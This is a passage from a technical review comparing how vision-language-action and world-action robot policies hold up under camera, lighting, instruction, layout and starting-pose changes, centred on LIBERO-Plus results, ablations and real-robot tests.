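Another option is to keep the architecture and train on more viewpoints. In *InfiNoVA*, Gottam, Rueckert and Dave (2026) recorded 70 demonstrations per task with five cameras, reconstructed the scene at each moment with Gaussian splatting, and rendered it from new positions. The action labels stay correct because only the camera moves. On four real tasks with randomly placed cameras, a small VLA trained on these views succeeded 5.4 times as often as one trained on the original view, and 1.7 times as often as one trained on all five real cameras. The comparison with the original view gives the new method an advantage, because the new views expanded 70 episodes to 7,000 and every policy made the same number of passes through its data, so the policy with more data trained for more steps.

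The new views also have to be accurate. Gottam and colleagues found that a rival method, which generates views from a single image, sometimes added objects from other tasks or left out part of the robot arm. The original action labels may then no longer match the images.

Tu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ViewPACT*, use varied views to teach geometry. Their demonstrations come from one fixed camera. During training, the network also receives simulated images from many viewpoints and has to predict where the gripper and the object are relative to the camera. In use it needs only ordinary colour images. With the same ACT network throughout, average success from unseen viewpoints on five simulated tasks was:

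| Extra training target | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 37.4% |
| Gripper position and orientation | 45.2% |
| Object position and orientation | 55.2% |
| Both | 78.4% |

The large gain from predicting both suggests that the policy has to learn the relation between gripper and object, as in VGP's position encoding. On four real tasks, adding object positions estimated automatically from the real images gave 68.1% success, compared with 3.1% for ordinary behaviour cloning from the fixed camera and 30.6% for the best alternative.

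The right training data can therefore make a standard architecture much more robust to camera changes. Whether varied data can fully replace built-in geometry depends on the amount of data. Every policy in VGP's random-camera tests had trained on varied cameras, yet the version with image positions remained 19 points behind. On one simulated task, Jiang and colleagues found that policies without camera geometry needed several times as many training cameras to match those with it, and a small gap remained even with the most cameras tested.

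## Vision-language-action models on LIBERO-Plus

The LIBERO-Plus benchmark, published in October 2025, tests how a policy copes not only with moved cameras but also with blurred images, reworded instructions and unusual starting poses of the arm. Most of the models in its results are VLAs.

### How a VLA produces an action

OpenVLA, an open-source VLA from 2024, turns an image and an instruction into a motion in four steps:

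1. Two pre-trained image networks convert the camera image into patch features.
2. A small two-layer network converts these features into the format that a language model takes as input.
3. A language model with 7 billion parameters processes the features together with the instruction.
4. The model outputs the action as a series of tokens, the units from which it would otherwise build text. Each token stands for one of 256 intervals in the range of one part of the action.

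If the hand can move up to 5 centimetres either way along an axis, each interval is about 0.4 millimetres wide. The developers started from a model that had learned from images and text, then trained it by behaviour cloning on more than 970,000 recorded robot runs. Users fine-tune it on demonstrations of their own tasks.

Newer VLAs differ mainly in the action head, the part that produces the motion. OpenVLA-OFT replaces the action tokens with a small network that outputs a chunk of continuous actions at once. π0, the predecessor of π0.5, generates a chunk by flow matching. π0-FAST returns to tokens but compresses the action sequence first.

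A world-action model usually starts from a network trained to generate video. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey, describes its training signal as future observations as well as actions. In its simplest form, the loss is

$$L=\lambda_A L_{\text{action}}+\lambda_F L_{\text{future}}$$

where the second term measures the error in the predicted future images and the two λ values set the balance. An action label is only a few numbers, while the next images also show whether the cup moved and the gripper made contact. But most of the next image looks like the current one, so a model can lower its loss by reproducing the wall behind the robot. Some world-action models generate a future before they act. Others predict it only during training, which makes them faster in use.

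### Seven kinds of change

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, started from the 40 standard LIBERO tasks and generated 14,000 altered versions. They removed those that all or most of their test models solved, balanced the rest, and kept 10,030:

| Group | What changes | Variants |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | distance, position or direction of the external camera | 1,599 |
| Starting pose | joint angles of the arm at the start | 1,550 |
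| Language | wording of the instruction | 1,537 |
| Light | colour, direction, highlights, shadows | 1,142 |
| Background | textures of the room and work surface | 1,076 |
| Sensor noise | three kinds of blur, fog, distortion as through textured glass | 1,601 |
| Layout | added objects, or a moved target object | 1,525 |

Only a new starting pose or a moved target requires the robot to move differently. The models were trained on standard LIBERO demonstrations without these changes. The figures below are success rates in per cent, and the "standard" column is for the unaltered tasks.

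| Model | Standard | Background | Light | Language | Layout | Noise | Camera | Starting pose | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 34.8 | 8.1 | 23.0 | 28.5 | 15.2 | 0.8 | 3.5 | 15.6 |
| WorldVLA | 79.1 | 17.1 | 43.7 | 41.6 | 38.0 | 10.9 | 0.1 | 27.9 | 25.0 |
| NORA | 87.9 | 58.6 | 45.7 | 65.1 | 62.1 | 12.8 | 2.2 | 37.0 | 39.0 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 81.0 | 69.0 | 69.6 | 31.9 | 21.2 | 1.8 | 46.2 | 42.9 |
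| π0 | 94.2 | 81.4 | 85.0 | 58.8 | 68.9 | 79.0 | 13.8 | 6.0 | 53.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3 | 93.6 | 76.8 | 70.5 | 69.9 | 49.9 | 10.4 | 38.7 | 55.8 |
| π0-FAST | 85.5 | 73.2 | 73.2 | 61.0 | 68.8 | 74.4 | 65.1 | 21.6 | 61.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, all tasks jointly | 97.6 | 91.0 | 92.7 | 81.0 | 68.7 | 78.6 | 55.6 | 21.7 | 67.9 |
| RIPT-VLA | 97.5 | 91.6 | 88.4 | 77.6 | 74.2 | 73.5 | 55.2 | 31.2 | 68.4 |
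| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 93.3 | 88.7 | 79.5 | 74.2 | 75.8 | 56.4 | 31.9 | 69.6 |

Six of the ten models solved at least 94% of the standard tasks, but their overall scores on the altered tasks in LIBERO-Plus ranged from 42.9% to 69.6%. UniVLA beat π0-FAST by almost 10 points on the standard tasks but trailed it by almost 19 on the altered ones.

No model reached 50% with new starting poses. Such a pose puts the arm outside the demonstrations from the first step, much as an accumulated error would. RIPT-VLA, which is OpenVLA-OFT trained further with reinforcement learning, did no better than the original in this group or overall. In the layout group, adding objects barely affected several models, but moving the target caused a large drop. Fei and colleagues take this drop as a sign that the models had memorised where objects stand.

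WorldVLA also learned to predict the next image, as a world-action model does, but it ranked second to last, so learning to predict future images is not enough to make a policy robust.

### What the wrist camera contributes

Some of the models also receive images from a camera on the robot's wrist. Removing the wrist images from OpenVLA-OFT lowered its score under camera changes from 56.4% to 10.4% and under sensor noise from 75.8% to 49.9%. Success with new backgrounds and starting poses did not fall. The benchmark moves only the external camera, so a policy with a wrist camera keeps one familiar view throughout the camera tests. In a more extreme test, Fei and colleagues replaced the external view of three models with a black image, and the models still succeeded 43.0%, 43.6% and 67.3% of the time. When both views were black, success fell almost to zero.

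The wrist camera can't explain all the differences in noise robustness. OpenVLA scored 15.2% and the version of OpenVLA-OFT without a wrist camera scored 49.9%, though both have the same pre-training and see only the external view. They differ in their action heads and fine-tuning, and the benchmark does not separate the effects of the two. The overall noise score combines slight blur with dense fog, so it does not show which kind of distortion causes the failures.

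Fei and colleagues also combined six of the changes in pairs, running 2,000 trials of OpenVLA-OFT per condition. The pairs consistently reduced performance more than they would have if the two changes had acted independently. Xie and colleagues' earlier finding that most pairs were about as hard as the harder change alone therefore does not hold for every policy and set of changes.

### Do the models read the instruction?

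Rewording the instruction lowered success by an average of 25 points, the second-smallest drop among the seven groups. A policy could withstand rewording because it interprets language well or because it makes little use of the instruction.

Fei and colleagues first left the instruction blank. OpenVLA-OFT did almost as well as before on the LIBERO tasks that vary the object, and much worse only on the long tasks. They then kept the scene the same but changed the instruction to name another object in it as the target. Success fell almost to zero, and the robot usually still fetched the original object. For example, when told to pick up the butter, it picked up the alphabet soup. The policy had seen how to pick up the butter, because butter was the target in another task.

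This resembles causal confusion. If each arrangement of objects appears with only one instruction in the demonstrations, the arrangement alone predicts the expert's action, and the policy can reach a low imitation error without using the instruction. The substitution test used the tasks where the problem was most pronounced, so it doesn't measure how often VLAs ignore instructions in general.

Real-robot tests suggest that a VLA can learn to follow instructions when the task depends on them. In *StarVLA-α*, Ye, Gao and colleagues (2026) had a robot place an egg in a four-by-four carton, following instructions such as "line 2, column 4". A policy that ignored the instruction would choose the right cell about once in 16 attempts. Their policy succeeded in 91.3% of trials with row and column combinations seen in training and 68.8% of trials with new ones.

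### Training on altered scenes

Fei and colleagues produced more than 20,000 altered demonstrations by replaying the original actions in changed scenes and keeping only the successful runs. They then fine-tuned the jointly trained OpenVLA-OFT on these demonstrations.

| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | 55.6 | 92.8 |
| Starting pose | 21.7 | 30.3 |
| Language | 81.0 | 85.8 |
| Light | 92.7 | 94.9 |
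| Background | 91.0 | 93.9 |
| Sensor noise | 78.6 | 89.3 |
| Layout | 68.7 | 77.6 |
| Overall | 67.9 | 79.5 |

The gain under camera changes is by far the largest, but the training cameras differed from the test cameras by only 5 degrees, so the test views were already close to familiar. The new data contained no changed starting poses or moved targets, because replayed actions would often miss. Changed starting poses remained the weakest group. As in the smaller augmentation studies, the data helped most with the changes they included. The comparison lacks a policy trained for the same extra time on ordinary demonstrations, so longer training may account for part of the improvement.

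### Scores in late 2026

By October 2026, several models had passed that 79.5% without training on LIBERO-Plus's altered scenes. One is the model from *ΔWAM* (2026), which changes what a world-action model learns to predict. Its video network predicts only how the compressed future images differ from the current one, so an unchanged wall contributes little to the target. A second network, which can simulate the result of an action, then estimates which parts of the future depend on what the robot does. For each demonstrated action, the researchers gave this simulator eight slightly different versions and recorded how the predicted futures changed. Training penalises errors in those directions more heavily:

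$$L_{\text{future}}=\frac{\lambda_R}{D}\lVert e\rVert^2+\frac{\lambda_T}{r}\lVert Q^{\top}e\rVert^2$$

Here e is the prediction error and D is how many numbers it contains. The r columns of Q are the directions that respond to the robot's action. With D = 1,000, r = 8 and equal weights, an error in one of these directions adds 126 times as much to the loss as an equally large error unrelated to the action. In use, the video network runs once, and a separate action network uses its features to produce a chunk of actions. The robot needs neither the simulator nor a generated video.

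The table compares this model with others. The last column gives the overall score recalculated from the group scores, weighted by the number of variants in each group.

| Model | Background | Light | Language | Layout | Noise | Camera | Starting pose | Overall, reported | Overall, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 (VLA) | 94.6 | 96.9 | 85.6 | 85.7 | 89.7 | 75.4 | 77.5 | 85.7 | 85.6 |
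| ΔWAM (world-action) | 94.1 | 86.8 | 91.2 | 58.4 | 96.4 | 60.9 | 96.2 | 87.8 | 82.8 |
| Cosmos Policy (world-action) | 88.9 | 96.5 | 81.7 | 82.2 | 92.7 | 75.8 | 63.3 | 82.2 | 82.2 |
| StarVLA-α, trained on several benchmarks (VLA) | 98.1 | 97.8 | 86.2 | 79.1 | 80.2 | 52.5 | 64.3 | 79.7 | 78.0 |
| X-VLA (VLA) | 96.0 | 88.2 | 75.7 | 71.8 | 62.7 | 23.4 | 89.7 | 71.4 | 70.5 |
| Fast-WAM (world-action) | 53.7 | 78.2 | 68.9 | 60.7 | 37.7 | 16.4 | 44.5 | 51.5 | 50.0 |

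*ΔWAM* reports a 2.1-point lead over π0.5 and defines the overall score as all successes divided by all trials. But weighting its group scores by the benchmark's task counts gives 82.8%, which would put it almost 3 points behind π0.5. Either the group scores or the overall score must be wrong, or the researchers tested a different mix of variants. The reported overall score for StarVLA-α is also slightly higher than the weighted score, because it is a plain average of the seven groups.

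The group scores are more useful than the ranking. ΔWAM succeeded in 96.2% of trials with new starting poses, where no model in the original test had reached 50%. But it failed in about 40% of trials when the camera moved or the layout changed. π0.5 would be a better choice for someone who plans to mount the camera differently in each workplace, regardless of which model has the higher overall score.

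The models rank differently on RoboTwin 2.0-Plus, which applies the same seven kinds of change to two-arm tasks. Fast-WAM scored 72.7% and π0.5 only 58.6%, although π0.5 had led by more than 30 points on LIBERO-Plus. ΔWAM scored 91.3% with changed layouts, so its weakness with layouts on LIBERO-Plus isn't a general property of the design. Its score with moved cameras was just 19.1%.

*OpenWAM* (2026) compared groups of world-action models and VLAs across several benchmarks. The world-action models did better under familiar conditions and the VLAs did better under changed ones, but enough varied pre-training data could make up for either weakness. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) found that distractors often disturbed world-action models less than VLAs. It compared existing models in simulation, so it can't establish that predicting the future caused this difference.

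### Action head, pre-training, data or size?

Ye and colleagues built StarVLA-α to test such explanations separately. It adds a small action head to Qwen3-VL, a general vision-language model with 4 billion parameters. It has no robot pre-training and receives neither joint readings nor past images. They kept the vision-language model, data and training procedure the same and swapped the action head. The LIBERO figures here are plain averages of the benchmark's four task groups. The other columns cover a simulated WidowX arm, two-armed tasks and a humanoid robot.

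| Action head | LIBERO | WidowX arm | Two arms, 50 demonstrations per task | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, continuous actions | 97.9 | 64.6 | 50.3 | 53.8 |
| Compressed action tokens, as in π0-FAST | 96.4 | 35.6 | 46.4 | 45.0 |
| Flow matching, as in GR00T | 98.1 | 65.3 | 48.8 | 52.8 |
| Flow matching, as in π0 | 97.3 | 65.9 | 50.8 | 48.9 |

The tokens did worst on every benchmark, while the three continuous heads performed similarly on all but the humanoid tasks. The four differ little on LIBERO because all of them nearly solve it.

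Further robot pre-training had much larger effects, some of them harmful. After training on Open X-Embodiment, a large dataset from many robots, success fell from 50.3% to 30.2% on the two-armed tasks and from 53.8% to 27.8% on the humanoid tasks. Pre-training on altered versions of the two-armed tasks raised success on those tasks to 79.7% but lowered it to 33.3% on the humanoid tasks. With ample demonstrations of the two-armed tasks, that pre-training barely helped (88.2% without it and 88.8% with it).

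Gao, Belkhale and colleagues had found the opposite on a real arm, where a larger collection of robot data more than doubled a VLA's success under shift. The StarVLA-α tests used the same training settings for every starting point, which may have suited the original vision-language model better. They also measured success on each benchmark's ordinary tests rather than under the changes in LIBERO-Plus.

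For a single model trained on all the benchmarks, the results on the humanoid tasks suggest that the starting weights and the batch size, the number of examples in each training step, matter more than the number of parameters:

| What varied | Humanoid success |
|---|---|
| Random starting weights → pre-trained Qwen3-VL | 28.8 → 57.3 |
| 2 → 4 billion parameters | 50.7 → 57.3 |
| 4 → 8 billion parameters | 57.3 → 58.2 |
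| 64 → 1,024 examples per training step | 40.0 → 59.2 |

Small differences in scores may not be meaningful, because the published tables list both 65.2% and 70.2% on the WidowX tasks for what appears to be the same model.

Ye and colleagues did not run any of these ablations on LIBERO-Plus. They tested only the version with the small continuous head, trained either on LIBERO alone or on all the benchmarks together. The jointly trained version scored about 2 points higher, but its additional data included scenes with varied lighting, clutter and backgrounds. Testing the effect of joint readings on LIBERO-Plus would be particularly useful. Adding them improved success on the two-armed tasks when demonstrations were scarce, but a new starting pose changes these readings, so a policy that relies on them could become less robust.

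### Why the leaderboard can't settle the question

Models on a LIBERO-Plus leaderboard differ in architecture, but also in pre-training, fine-tuning, cameras and size. Comparisons within one model family show how much these other factors can matter:

| What changed | Model | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Another run under the same model name | π0 | 53.6 → 69.4 |
| Wrist camera added | OpenVLA-OFT | 55.8 → 69.6 |
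| Training on altered scenes | OpenVLA-OFT, all tasks jointly | 67.9 → 79.5 |
| Extra weight on action-dependent errors | ΔWAM | 79.0 → 87.8 |
| Module that weights image patches | OpenVLA-OFT | 69.6 → 72.6 |

*ΔWAM* lists both π0 scores in its results table, with no explanation there for the difference. The conclusion about action heads depends on which score is used. The original π0 scored 8 points lower than π0-FAST, which would favour action tokens, but the new run scored 8 points higher. With 10,030 trials per model, chance in the test runs can't account for gaps this large.

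The last row is the closest to a test of architecture. *DIVA* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) added a module to OpenVLA-OFT that uses the image and the instruction to give each image patch a relevance between 0 and 1, then weakens the features of patches with low relevance. The new policy's overall score had a standard deviation of about 0.4 points across five training runs, so the 3-point gain is probably real. But the baseline was the published OpenVLA-OFT model, so part of the gain could come from differences in training.

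Larger changes to the architecture may matter more. *Faster-WAM* (2026) compares two world-action models built on the same pre-trained video network. They did about equally well on standard LIBERO, but the one with more of its capacity in the video network did better on LIBERO-Plus. Most comparisons between leaderboard entries don't hold even the pre-trained network constant.

### Do real robots agree?

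In *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained four policies to grasp a surgical thread. All the demonstrations showed a blue surgical drape around the practice tissue. For the test, they removed the drape, exposing the cluttered table. Each success rate comes from 20 trials.

| Policy | Parameters | With drape | Without drape |
|---|---|---|---|
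| π0 | 3.5 billion | 75% | 50% |
| SmolVLA | 450 million | 65% | 40% |
| Diffusion Policy | 263 million | 65% | 10% |
| ACT | 52 million | 50% | 10% |

Without the drape, the two VLAs succeeded in 18 of 40 trials and the other two policies in 4 of 40. Wang and colleagues attribute this gap to the VLAs' frozen, pre-trained vision-language networks. Their explanation fits the earlier evidence on pre-trained visual features, but the policies also differ in size and action head. Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA did equally well with the drape, so basic skill can't explain the difference between them without it.

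Even for a VLA, a new background hurt performance more on a real robot than in simulation. π0 lost a third of its successes on the robot, while its LIBERO-Plus score with new backgrounds was about 13 points below its standard score. ΔWAM and π0.5 both scored above 94% with new backgrounds on LIBERO-Plus, but each did much worse on at least one real task when the tabletop background changed. ΔWAM's average progress at wiping a whiteboard fell from 0.80 to 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, though each figure comes from only three trials. At moving ingredients, π0.5's progress fell from 0.73 to 0.10, while ΔWAM's fell only from 0.63 to 0.60.

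StarVLA-α held up better in its developers' own tests with a real arm, where its average success over three tasks fell from 85.3% under familiar conditions to 76.3% with new objects, colours, positions or instructions. It also beat π0.5 on RoboChallenge, a public test on real robots, with 33.6% success against 12.7% across 11 tasks on one type of arm. π0.5 had led by at least 6 points on LIBERO-Plus, so the higher score there did not predict which model would succeed more often on a real robot. The two results don't contradict each other, because RoboChallenge doesn't isolate the effect of a shift.
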